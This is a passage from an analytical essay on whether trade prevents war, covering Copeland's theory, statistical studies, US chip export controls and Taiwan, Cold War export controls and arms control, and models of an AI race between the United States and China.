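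Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is harder for Copeland's theory to explain. Oil and gas exports provided more than half of the Russian government's revenue, and the European Union had kept buying after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Copeland thinks this made President Putin confident that Europe would do little if he invaded again. But under Copeland's theory, a leader who expects his exports to continue should be cautious. Copeland adds that Russia feared it would later have to compete with Ukrainian gas in Europe. Prospectors had found about two trillion cubic metres of gas in eastern Ukraine in 2010, and Western companies were preparing to develop it. This is possible, but Copeland considers this motive secondary to Putin's fears about NATO and his imperial ambitions. If both good and bad expectations about trade can explain an invasion, the theory is hard to test.

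Copeland's book covers 40 periods of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991, and he finds support for his theory in about 87 percent of them. Fordham objects that all of these periods ended in a crisis or war, so they can't show how often trade kept countries out of trouble. Copeland leaves out, for example, the long peace between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. Shea objects that the statistical studies Copeland cites don't measure expected trade. Copeland replies that nobody can survey dead leaders about what they expected, so the best evidence is in historical documents. This is a fair defence of using documents, but it doesn't answer Fordham's objection to his choice of cases.

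### What the statistics show

Statistical studies avoid some of this selection by including peaceful years. For each pair of countries in each year, researchers usually record whether the two had a militarized dispute, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used force against the other.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied 1950 to 1985 and found that pairs of countries that traded more relative to national income were less likely to come into conflict. But Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covered 1870 to 1938, found that countries closely linked by trade had more disputes, while trade had no effect on whether they went to war. Her data had 14,341 yearly observations, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Peace was most likely between partners that depended on each other equally.

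The studies differ partly in how they measure trade. Oneal and Russett divided trade between two countries by national income, while Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. Suppose a fairly closed country has total trade worth 10 percent of its income and does 40 percent of that trade with one neighbour. An open country has total trade worth 80 percent of its income and does 5 percent of it with one partner. Each country's trade with that partner is worth 4 percent of its income, but by Barbieri's measure the first country is eight times as dependent.

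Distance also matters, because neighbours trade more and have more to fight about. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri accounted for shared borders but not for distance. In 1999, Oneal and Russett looked more closely at distance and trade and again found that trade reduced conflict.

In a 2007 article, Erik Gartzke argued that trade is only part of the explanation, and that economic development, open financial markets and coordinated monetary policy also reduce conflict by giving states less to fight about and making the losses from fighting easier to foresee. Some studies of this kind find that democracy has no clear effect of its own once they account for economic ties. The two effects are hard to separate because democracies also tend to trade more.

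Martin and colleagues tested their prediction that trade with one country and trade with all the others have opposite effects on the risk of a dispute. They used 223,788 yearly observations from 1950 to 2000 and a logit model, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. They then estimated how likely a dispute in 2000 would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The table gives the yearly risk of a dispute between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

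| Assumption | Yearly risk of a dispute |
|---|---|
| All trade as in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else as in 1970 | 3.41% |
| Both as in 1970 | 3.67% |

Growth in trade between neighbours lowered their risk by about 7 percent, but growth in their trade with other countries raised it by about 31 percent. Together, the two raised the risk by 21 percent. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

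The model's average for distant countries would suggest that trade makes almost no difference to the risk between the United States and China, but it may not apply to them. Distance matters in the model because distant countries usually have few disputes that could escalate, whereas the United States and China have a serious one over Taiwan.

Recent American tariffs and controls have reduced direct trade between the two countries, while each has found other trading partners. If Martin and colleagues are right, this is the worse combination for peace, because both changes reduce what the two countries would lose by fighting each other.

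### Cause, effect and the shortage of wars

Peaceful relations can cause trade as well as result from it. Companies avoid countries that their government may soon be fighting, and conflict reduces trade. Martin and colleagues found that a dispute cut trade between the two countries by more than 35 percent, and that trade took about 17 years to return to normal. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny modelled both effects together in 2004, they found stronger evidence that conflict affects trade than the reverse. In 2007, Michael Ward, Randolph Siverson and Xun Cao accounted for geography and for links between disputes, and found no relationship between trade and conflict.

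Martin and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by using trade from four years before each observation, so that a new dispute couldn't be the reason for low trade. They also looked for changes in trade that had outside causes, such as European tariff cuts on goods from many poor countries. These cuts changed how much two African neighbours, for example, traded with the rest of the world, but probably had little to do with any quarrel between them. If disputes become more common after such a change, trade is more likely to be the cause.

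Their evidence that trade with the rest of the world raises the risk of conflict between two countries is stronger than their evidence for the popular claim that trade between the two lowers it. When they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, trade with the rest of the world still raised the risk, but trade between the two no longer had a clear effect. They attribute this to poor trade data for countries in conflict, which may be right.

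Wars are also too rare for a precise estimate of trade's effect. Suppose half of Barbieri's observations had high trade and half had low trade. If high trade halved the risk of war, about five of the 14 wars should fall in the high-trade half and nine in the other. But if trade had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 42 percent of the time. The actual data are even less informative, because one large war involves many pairs of countries at once. Barbieri's finding that trade had no effect on wars is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

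Researchers get more data by counting smaller disputes, but these may have different causes from wars. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, note that a dispute can be posturing, or a minor incident caused by the increased contact that trade brings. For example, fishing boats and coastguards may clash more often when trade grows, without making a major war more likely.

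### What a country should do if it expects to lose its chips

Copeland compares China's access to advanced chips to Japan's access to oil. He wrote in August 2022 that China depended on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. If Beijing believed that the United States would cut off this supply, it might seize the island before China's economy fell behind. A prominent Chinese economist had said in June 2022 that China should take Taiwan's chip factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised the Biden administration to assure China that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, even if it could not get the machines for making them.

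Less than two months later, the United States introduced its first broad controls on advanced AI chips. China hasn't attacked Taiwan in the four years since. This shows that losing access to one critical input does not lead directly to war, but it doesn't refute Copeland, because China can still buy most other chips and sell its own goods around the world.

On Copeland's theory, a government in this position should first try to negotiate, as Japan did, and look for substitutes. War makes sense only if it would bring back what the country has lost or stop its decline. In the earlier example, a country that expects war to leave it with 95 may fight if the chance of continued trade is low enough. If war would leave it with only 70, it should stay at peace even if it is certain to be cut off, since peace without trade would still leave it with 85. Japan could hope to capture oilfields in the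 Dutch East Indies, but China would have more trouble capturing a chip industry.

The embargoes on Japan and today's chip controls also create different time pressures. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview with a historian of sanctions, compares the two and uses the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for a government's sense that it is running out of time. Japan's ships and aircraft burned oil every day, so each month of waiting made it weaker. Chips keep working after deliveries stop, and China's own chipmaking is improving. As long as Chinese leaders think they are catching up, they have good reason to wait.

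Chinese leaders would have less reason to wait if the United States extended its controls to ordinary chips and to Chinese exports in general, or if they decided that their substitutes would come too late. Following the advice to reassure Beijing is also risky, because chips bought in peacetime can strengthen the Chinese armed forces. American officials therefore have to weigh Chinese military progress against the risk of a desperate decision by Beijing. Copeland's theory identifies this trade-off but doesn't establish how much military progress they should accept.

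### Taiwan's chip industry as a shield

Many people call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because they think China needs the chips too much to risk destroying the factories, and other countries need them enough to help defend the island. China's behaviour in August 2022 offers some support for this view. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China held large military exercises and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm products, but not of chips.

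Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, think the whole supply chain shields Taiwan, not only TSMC. If TSMC could work with Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, its factories would be a reason to invade. But it needs Dutch lithography machines with German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the most advanced machines remotely. China could therefore capture the factories and still be unable to make the chips.

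This is a good argument that China couldn't profit by seizing the factories, but a weaker one that China wouldn't attack, because Beijing has other reasons to want Taiwan. It claimed the island for decades before TSMC existed. If Chinese leaders decided to go to war for unification, the factories would be one of many losses, and probably a smaller one than the loss of trade with rich countries.

The United States also has more reason to defend Taiwan while its AI companies depend on Taiwanese factories, which could deter China. But if deterrence failed, the same dependence would make a wider war more likely. China may also consider how much losing the factories would hurt the United States. The earlier formula for relative gains, $U = V - rR$, shows how export controls could change this calculation. The example below uses invented losses, covers only chips, and assumes that China gives America's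 losses half the weight of its own ($r = 0.5$).

| Situation | China's loss | America's loss | Value to China of losing the factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy advanced chips | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| China already mostly cut off | 4 | 10 | +1 |
| China cut off, America has its own factories | 4 | 5 | −1.5 |

Cutting China off gives it less to lose if the factories are destroyed. In the second row, China would gain relative to the United States, though the other harm from a war would normally far outweigh that gain. Building new factories in the United States reduces China's incentive to attack because losing the existing ones would hurt the United States less.

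Pham and Scholten worry that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make its own chips. That is plausible, but American chip factories could also plausibly make the United States safer. Which effect is larger depends on why the United States would fight. If it would defend Taiwan mainly for its chips, the factories weaken deterrence. If it would do so mainly to protect its allies and its military position in Asia, the factories make it safer without changing much else. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC plant in Arizona as a useful hedge and object mainly to moving the whole supply chain to the United States.

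People who want to deter China also disagree about export controls. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), considers whether restricting chipmaking tools more widely would keep China reliant on imported chips for longer, and so give it more to lose. Pham and Scholten think broad controls make China replace foreign suppliers faster, and they want narrow controls with clear conditions for ending them. The effect probably varies by product. Restrictions on lithography machines can prolong dependence because China is unlikely to have a working version of the most advanced ones before 2030. Restrictions on simpler tools may instead end dependence, as Austria-Hungary's livestock ban did for Serbia.

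Taiwan's chip industry also gives it less protection against measures short of an invasion. A naval blockade would leave the factories standing, and Beijing could lift it in return for concessions. But the factories need regular deliveries of gases and chemicals, so a blockade long enough to make Taiwan give in might also stop production of the chips that China still buys.

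## How far the Cold War comparison holds

For more than forty years the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war while trading very little with each other. They also agreed to limit some of the weapons they feared most. If the US rivalry with China resembles that one, peace and cooperation on AI may not require much trade.

### The case for a second cold war

The historian Niall Ferguson has argued since at least 2020 that "Cold War II" has begun. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the American lead in AI with the four years after 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He expects a crisis over Taiwan like the one over Cuba in 1962.

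The AI rivalry between the United States and China does resemble the Cold War. Two countries are far ahead of all others, one a democracy and the other a one-party communist state. The technology they compete over has obvious military uses, and each is recruiting partners, the United States through Pax Silica and China through its AI cooperation organization. In Semafor's *Dmitri Alperovitch says Washington on Cold War footing against China*, Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, adds an arms race, a space race, a race for military bases and a great deal of spying. He expected large differences when he began a book on the subject, but he says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch* that he came to think the two conflicts "almost exactly the same".

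Brands and Gaddis (2021), in *The new cold war*, defend the term "cold war" more carefully than some, accepting it for any long international rivalry but not if it means a repeat of the struggle that ended around 1990.

Critics object to different parts of the comparison. Fair Observer's *Cold War II Has No Script* (2026) argues that there is no contest today between two visions of how everyone should live. In *The End of the Second Cold War*, Haiminis and Yeger (2026) think a second cold war took place but ended by late 2025, when Washington began to describe China more as an economic competitor than as an ideological enemy. Their evidence is mostly about language and attitudes. Policy has softened less, since a new American rule on remote access to chips took effect the day before they published the essay.

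*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications that used the phrase. Some critics in the review say that technology companies use it to resist regulation, or that it encourages the military competition it describes. Others say that it exaggerates China's abilities, much as Americans in the 1950s feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that did not exist. This last criticism has become much less convincing. One of its supporters counted 61 notable American AI models and 15 Chinese ones, but such a count is a poor measure of how good the models are, and DeepSeek released a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model only four months after that model appeared.

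### The two rivalries in numbers

| | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's share of American goods imports | Under 1% in the 1970s and 1980s | 9.3% in 2025 |
| American direct investment in the rival | Almost none, since Soviet law barred foreign ownership until 1987 | More than $100 billion |
| Rival's students in the United States | A few dozen a year on official exchanges | About 266,000 in 2024–25 |
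| Joint research | Mostly official projects, such as the Apollo–Soyuz space flight of 1975 | 47,715 joint articles in one database |
| Shares of world output | US about 22%, Soviet Union about 9% (1973) | US 24%, China 17% (2021) |
| America's allies | Modest trade with the Soviet Union | Often heavy trade with China |

The 2021 output shares come from the Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the “New Cold War” Forget the “First Cold War”* and use market exchange rates. The 1973 shares come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who adjusted for price differences between countries. Ferguson said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that, with a price adjustment, China's economy has been larger than America's since 2014, while the Soviet economy never exceeded 44 percent of America's.

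The comparison therefore works much better for military and technological competition than for economics. Ferguson himself told the World Economic Forum that the economic relationship with China is "much, much more developed" than the one with the Soviet Union ever was. Defense Priorities' *Dropping the Cold War Framework in U.S.-China Competition* (2024) argues that this difference is reason enough to abandon the comparison, because policies designed for an enemy with a separate economy may do a lot of damage at home when the economies are connected.

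### How CoCom worked

The American chip controls have a Cold War precedent. NATO could not match the Soviet bloc's troop numbers, so it relied on better weapons and tried to keep the technology behind them out of Soviet hands. The United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953, including West Germany and Japan.

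CoCom was secretive, and the most detailed account of its work is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1979). CoCom had no treaty and could not punish anyone. The members adopted rules unanimously, and each government enforced them under its own laws. They kept one list of weapons, one of nuclear materials, and one of industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most disputes were about the industrial goods. To sell an embargoed item, a company needed its government to request an exception, and any member could block the request.

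American money helped hold the group together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while all trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under an American law, countries that sold banned goods could lose their aid, though the United States never carried out this threat. By 1955 the trade had grown to $2.5 billion and the aid had fallen to $2 billion. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

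In the 1970s the members approved most requests for exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States was the strictest member and objected to 30 of those 31, but American companies received almost half of the exceptions approved in 1978, partly because they led the world in computers.

Enforcement was uneven. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, illegally supplied the Soviet Union with precision milling machines, which could make quieter submarine propellers. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes another growing problem, which was that newly industrialising countries outside CoCom had learned to make many of the goods on its lists. CoCom's members had to either persuade these countries to adopt the same controls or drop the controls themselves. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the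 Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over each other's sales.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

*Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) notes that Western Europe traded less with the Soviet Union than with Africa in the early 1980s. The exception was natural gas. A planned pipeline from Siberia was expected to help raise European imports of Soviet gas from about 25.5 billion cubic metres in 1980 to nearly 54 billion in 1988. The Soviet Union would then supply about 30 percent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, but only 5 to 6 percent of Western Europe's total energy.

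President Ronald Reagan's administration feared that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend the income on Western technology. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Reagan banned American companies from selling equipment for the pipeline, giving the European allies about five hours' warning.

The ban left a gap because European companies were building the pipeline's compressors with a rotor patented by the American company General Electric, and a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make the same part. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences. French, British, Italian and German companies defied him, and the United States cut them off from American oil and gas equipment, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt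 and Gold, 1982). The French foreign minister, quoted in Shagina's article on a later Russian pipeline, called the American policy "economic warfare on her allies".

Europe's governments wanted to depend less on Middle Eastern oil, and some hoped that trade would steady relations with Moscow. They also wanted the work, since Soviet orders for pipeline equipment could reach $10–15 billion during a recession. Britain had less at stake than its neighbours, but The Spectator (1982) put potential British losses at 3,200 jobs and £134 million in contracts. Europeans could also see that Reagan had ended an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, which helped American farmers.

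Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, and the pipeline opened in 1984. The dispute shows that a country's total trade with a rival does not reliably predict whether it will accept controls. The gas deal was a small part of Europe's economy, but the losses from cancelling it would have fallen on particular companies and workers during a recession.

American pressure also failed because the United States did not control a chokepoint. Hardt and Gold thought the Soviet Union could find most of the equipment elsewhere, though sometimes of lower quality. By contrast, only the Netherlands can supply the most advanced lithography machines, and they contain American technology. The Netherlands may have more to lose from today's controls than Britain had in 1982, but it would also find an American order harder to defy.

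### Controlling a commercial technology

The exceptions CoCom approved in 1977 were worth $214 million in total, or a little over $1 billion at today's prices. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips despite American controls. A government that restricts AI chips interferes with a much larger business than CoCom usually did, and private companies need that income to develop their next products.

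Losses could be much larger if controls spread to other goods. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a complete break with China would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He favors cutting ties only in selected areas, and notes that separating the chip industry alone would hurt companies in friendly places, above all Taiwan.

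Production is spread across several countries, so each important supplier has an informal veto. An American ban achieves little if Japan keeps selling an equivalent. CoCom had the same problem, but its members mostly agreed that the Soviet army threatened them. Many NATO members don't see China as a direct threat to their own security, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society, and many Asian countries rely on the United States for defence and on China for trade. The United States can sometimes compel these countries to cooperate, but they have less reason to do so willingly than CoCom's members had.

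Another difference is that China can retaliate. The Soviet Union could supply gas to Europe or withhold it, but it had nothing like China's control over the materials and components that Western technology companies need. CoCom's members could argue mainly about lost sales, while countries that restrict chip exports today also have to consider whether retaliation will stop their own factories.

### Why the Cold War was not zero-sum

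In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), an influential book on nuclear strategy, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that completely opposed interests are rare even in war, with wars of extermination as the main exception. Enemies usually have mixed motives, because they want different outcomes but also share an interest in avoiding some. Schelling's argument contradicts the zero-sum view of military competition, which is how people often remember the Cold War and how the Alexander Hamilton Society describes military competition in general.

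Schelling was especially interested in the danger that each side might attack only because it expected the other to. Suppose two nuclear powers can each wait or strike, with the following invented payoffs.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −50 |
| A strikes | −50, −100 | −80, −80 |

In this stag hunt, both countries do best if both wait, but a country that is about to be attacked loses less by attacking too. If A thinks B will strike with probability $p$, A loses an average of $100p$ by waiting and $50 + 30p$ by striking. Striking is therefore better for A only if $p$ is above about 71 percent.

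Now suppose both countries put missiles on submarines that the other can't find, so that striking first does little to prevent retaliation. If a country loses 90 when it strikes alone and 95 when both strike, A should strike only if $p$ is above about 95 percent. Each country is safer when the other's weapons can survive an attack, because a rival that doesn't fear losing its weapons has less reason to fire them early. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, anything that made B safer would make A worse off.

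The formula for relative gains, $U = V - rR$, leads to the same conclusion. With $r = 1$, a government would value a lone first strike at $-50 + 100 = 50$ and would attack a waiting rival. Neither superpower attacked the other, even when only the United States had atomic bombs. Moral objections and doubts about military success also held them back, but their behaviour is hard to reconcile with a contest in which every Soviet loss was an American gain.

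### Agreements without much trade

The two governments acted on their shared interests in a series of agreements.

| Year | Agreement | Danger that both wanted to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | A direct line between Washington and Moscow | Misunderstandings in a crisis |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Radioactive fallout |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | More countries with nuclear weapons |
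| 1972 | Limits on missiles and missile defences | An expensive and unstable arms race |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Collisions between warships |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Missiles in Europe that left little warning time |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear materials. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is so low, since allies also decided they didn't need their own weapons because the United States protected them.

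The superpowers also helped each other avoid accidents. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a warhead, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks. After the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in 1986, both countries signed conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping with emergencies. In 1988 they agreed to cooperate on the safety of civilian reactors, and the following year nuclear operators from both sides helped found a worldwide association to learn from each other's mistakes.

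The Soviet Union supplied less than 1 percent of American imports throughout these years, so economic interdependence can't be a requirement for cooperation between rivals. Trade may still help. Copeland found that American decisions on trade often had a significant effect on Soviet cooperation, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles in 1972, the same year they signed a trade agreement. But the Soviet Union rejected that trade agreement in January 1975, after Congress tied it to freer emigration. The arms talks continued anyway and produced another treaty in 1979, although the US Senate never approved it.

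Fear of nuclear war was probably the main reason the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. Both governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas experts still disagree about the worst dangers of AI. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, notes that the U.S. and Chinese governments can't yet agree on which risks are the most serious. He still thinks they can cooperate without trust or consensus. The Cold War record supports him on trust, but it provides less evidence that governments can cooperate when they disagree about the danger itself.

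### Whether integration makes the rivalry more dangerous

Some people think China is a more dangerous rival than the Soviet Union was because its economy is closely tied to America's. The Washington Examiner's *Cold War 2.0* (2026) argues that China used Western markets and universities to grow strong and then made itself hard to replace. China's economy was 6 percent the size of America's in 1990 and is now more than three quarters as large. Ferguson goes further in slides for an LSE lecture, suggesting that unequal dependence helped cause the new cold war.

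These arguments are convincing on one point, that an integrated rival is harder to oppose. The United States could restrict Soviet technology imports without endangering its own supply of magnets. But a rival that is hard to oppose is not necessarily more likely to start a war. Washington and Moscow came close to nuclear war over Cuba although they barely traded, so economic separation did not make them safe.

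The Alexander Hamilton Society draws a better argument from Copeland's theory. The Soviet Union had little trade to lose, so more trade could only improve its prospects, whereas China has a lot to lose. A policy that makes the United States independent while keeping China dependent could push Beijing to act before it is too late. By Copeland's reasoning, people who see integration as a threat could bring on the conflict they fear if they cut trade ties quickly or one-sidedly.

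Integration also creates targets that the Cold War lacked. Ferguson thinks China may try to take control of trade with Taiwan, perhaps by collecting customs duties there, before the American lead in AI becomes overwhelming. No single factory in West Berlin mattered to Soviet or American power as much as TSMC's factories now matter to China and the United States. This raises the risk of conflict over Taiwan, although China's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry.

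### What carries over to AI

Sharing safety methods is probably the most useful precedent. A lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer without making the warhead more powerful. Some AI safety work is similar, such as methods for detecting model theft. Other work is harder to share because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better weapon or a more competitive product.

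Limits on the technology itself are a weaker parallel. The nuclear powers tried to stop the spread of the bomb, and Ferguson wants the United States and China to do much the same with AI models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) reports that Ferguson, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and researcher Lisa Klaassen also propose release rules for models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but accept that compliance would be hard to monitor.

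Building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. Governments could count missile silos from space. A trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy, and Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb, and few countries have built one since. Governments would have to negotiate and update an agreement on AI models much faster, or have it cover something easier to count, such as large collections of chips.

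The Cold War also suggests that a country may resist limits while it is behind. Ferguson writes that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to limit its main nuclear forces until it had caught up, but thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946 too, when it opposed an American plan to put atomic energy under international control because it feared the plan would preserve the American lead. China could have the same objection to a limit on AI that left the United States with the best models and most of the chips.

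## What advanced AI does to the payoffs

A country will find it much harder to accept a limit that preserves a rival's lead if that lead could become permanent. The best case for calling the AI rivalry zero-sum is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, could make a lead permanent. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else for good, past gains from trade would matter little, because the loser couldn't use them to protect itself and the winner would no longer need its trading partners.

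### How a lead could become permanent

AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. If each new version speeds up the research behind the next, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion, a country that starts a few months ahead could keep widening its lead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that advanced AI would change what makes a country rich. A large group of AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, so a country can turn capital into labour by buying chips. Its economic power would then depend less on its population than on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it.

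Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers an economy that grows faster and faster once AI can do most human work. The leading country could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output. If two countries follow the same growth path but one is a fixed time behind, the leader's economy is larger by the factor it grew during that lag. The table gives the leader's share of the two countries' combined output.

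| Growth in a year | Leader one year ahead | Leader three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 51% | 50% |
| Twofold | 67% | 54% |
| Tenfold | 91% | 64% |
| Hundredfold | 99% | 76% |

A one-year lead hardly matters at today's growth rates, but if economies grew a hundredfold each year, it would give the leader about 99 percent of combined output. With a three-month lead, the leader would reach that share only if economies grew about 100 million-fold a year, which no economy that needs mines and factories could do. The argument therefore depends on a lead that is long or gets longer.

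A country might gain a military lead without such extreme growth. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of military lead. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat rivals in most ways short of nuclear war, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their power grids and other infrastructure. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or building an impenetrable missile defence, so they would survive only if it let them.

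### Why a lead might not last

In its article, Forethought finds one objection fairly convincing: countries that are behind can copy the leader. It concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Trying to outgrow the rest of the world would be expensive, because the leader would have to give up much of the trade that was making it rich. Its companies could earn more by selling abroad and building factories where materials and power are cheap, and foreign governments would tax those factories. The leader would still need Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, at least at first.

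Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how copying can keep a follower close to the leader without taking it into the lead. In his example, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured the 81 percent.

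Espionage could also help a follower, and some analysts think it would make any advantage short-lived. But copying through espionage could become harder just when a lead becomes most valuable. Once AI does most of the research, fewer people will know the important secrets, so a rival will have fewer people to bribe or hire away. The most advanced AI may also be the best at protecting its owner's networks.

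Nuclear weapons are another limit on dominance. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent attacker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure. They compare people guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal with gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Even if Fearon is right, a nuclear arsenal mainly protects a country from conquest, and is much less useful against a rival that takes over the country's export markets or quietly breaks into its computers.

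These objections make permanent dominance less likely but don't rule it out. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* goes further and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. That forecast is reasonable for the AI of the next few years, but harder to defend for machines that do nearly all research better than people.

### Invention and adoption

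Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the paper on strategic assets with Dafoe, argues in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies have an impact only when they spread to the people who could use them. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to focus on invention. In his view, as in his earlier comparison of AI with electricity, the country that adopts the technology most widely gains the most.

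His main historical example is the late nineteenth century, when German companies led in chemicals. American industry gained more from machine tools, which it used in many kinds of factory, partly because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

Suppose a new AI system raises productivity by 30 percent wherever people use it. Country A invents it but after ten years uses it in only a fifth of its economy, so its output rises by 6 percent. Country B copies it two years after A invents it but uses it in three fifths of its economy, so its output rises by 18 percent, three times A's gain.

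Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because more of its universities and colleges train AI engineers well. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he therefore advises Washington to focus on "running fast" rather than restricting China's access to technology.

Even if Ding is right, the rivalry remains, because B still overtakes A in the example. But B does so slowly, and A can respond by training more engineers.

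The history of electricity may be a poor guide to superintelligence. People had to rewire factories to use electricity, whereas AI may be able to do much of the engineering that its own adoption requires. Adoption would still take time, because companies need power, machinery, legal permission and managers who trust the results, but it might take years instead of decades. An early lead would then be more valuable than it was with electricity.

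### The first model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus $s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster.

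A team's own success is worth 1 to it, another team's success is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the $n$ teams knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the loss balance when

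$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. The paper also covers teams that know their own skill and teams that know everyone's. For two teams and $\mu = 1$, its formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
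|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every row. Surprisingly, teams' ignorance of their own and each other's capabilities does too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to skip safety precautions.

*The Closing Window* (2026) nevertheless recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their large AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. This recommendation is compatible with the model. The teams in the model can't make a deal, so information only intensifies the race, but governments that can make a deal may need the same information to decide when to stop.

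Armstrong and his colleagues suggested reducing enmity by sharing technology and discoveries, combining projects or agreeing on common aims. But their model doesn't allow for a disaster being worse for a team than a hated rival's victory, even if the disaster kills everyone.

### When disaster is worse than losing

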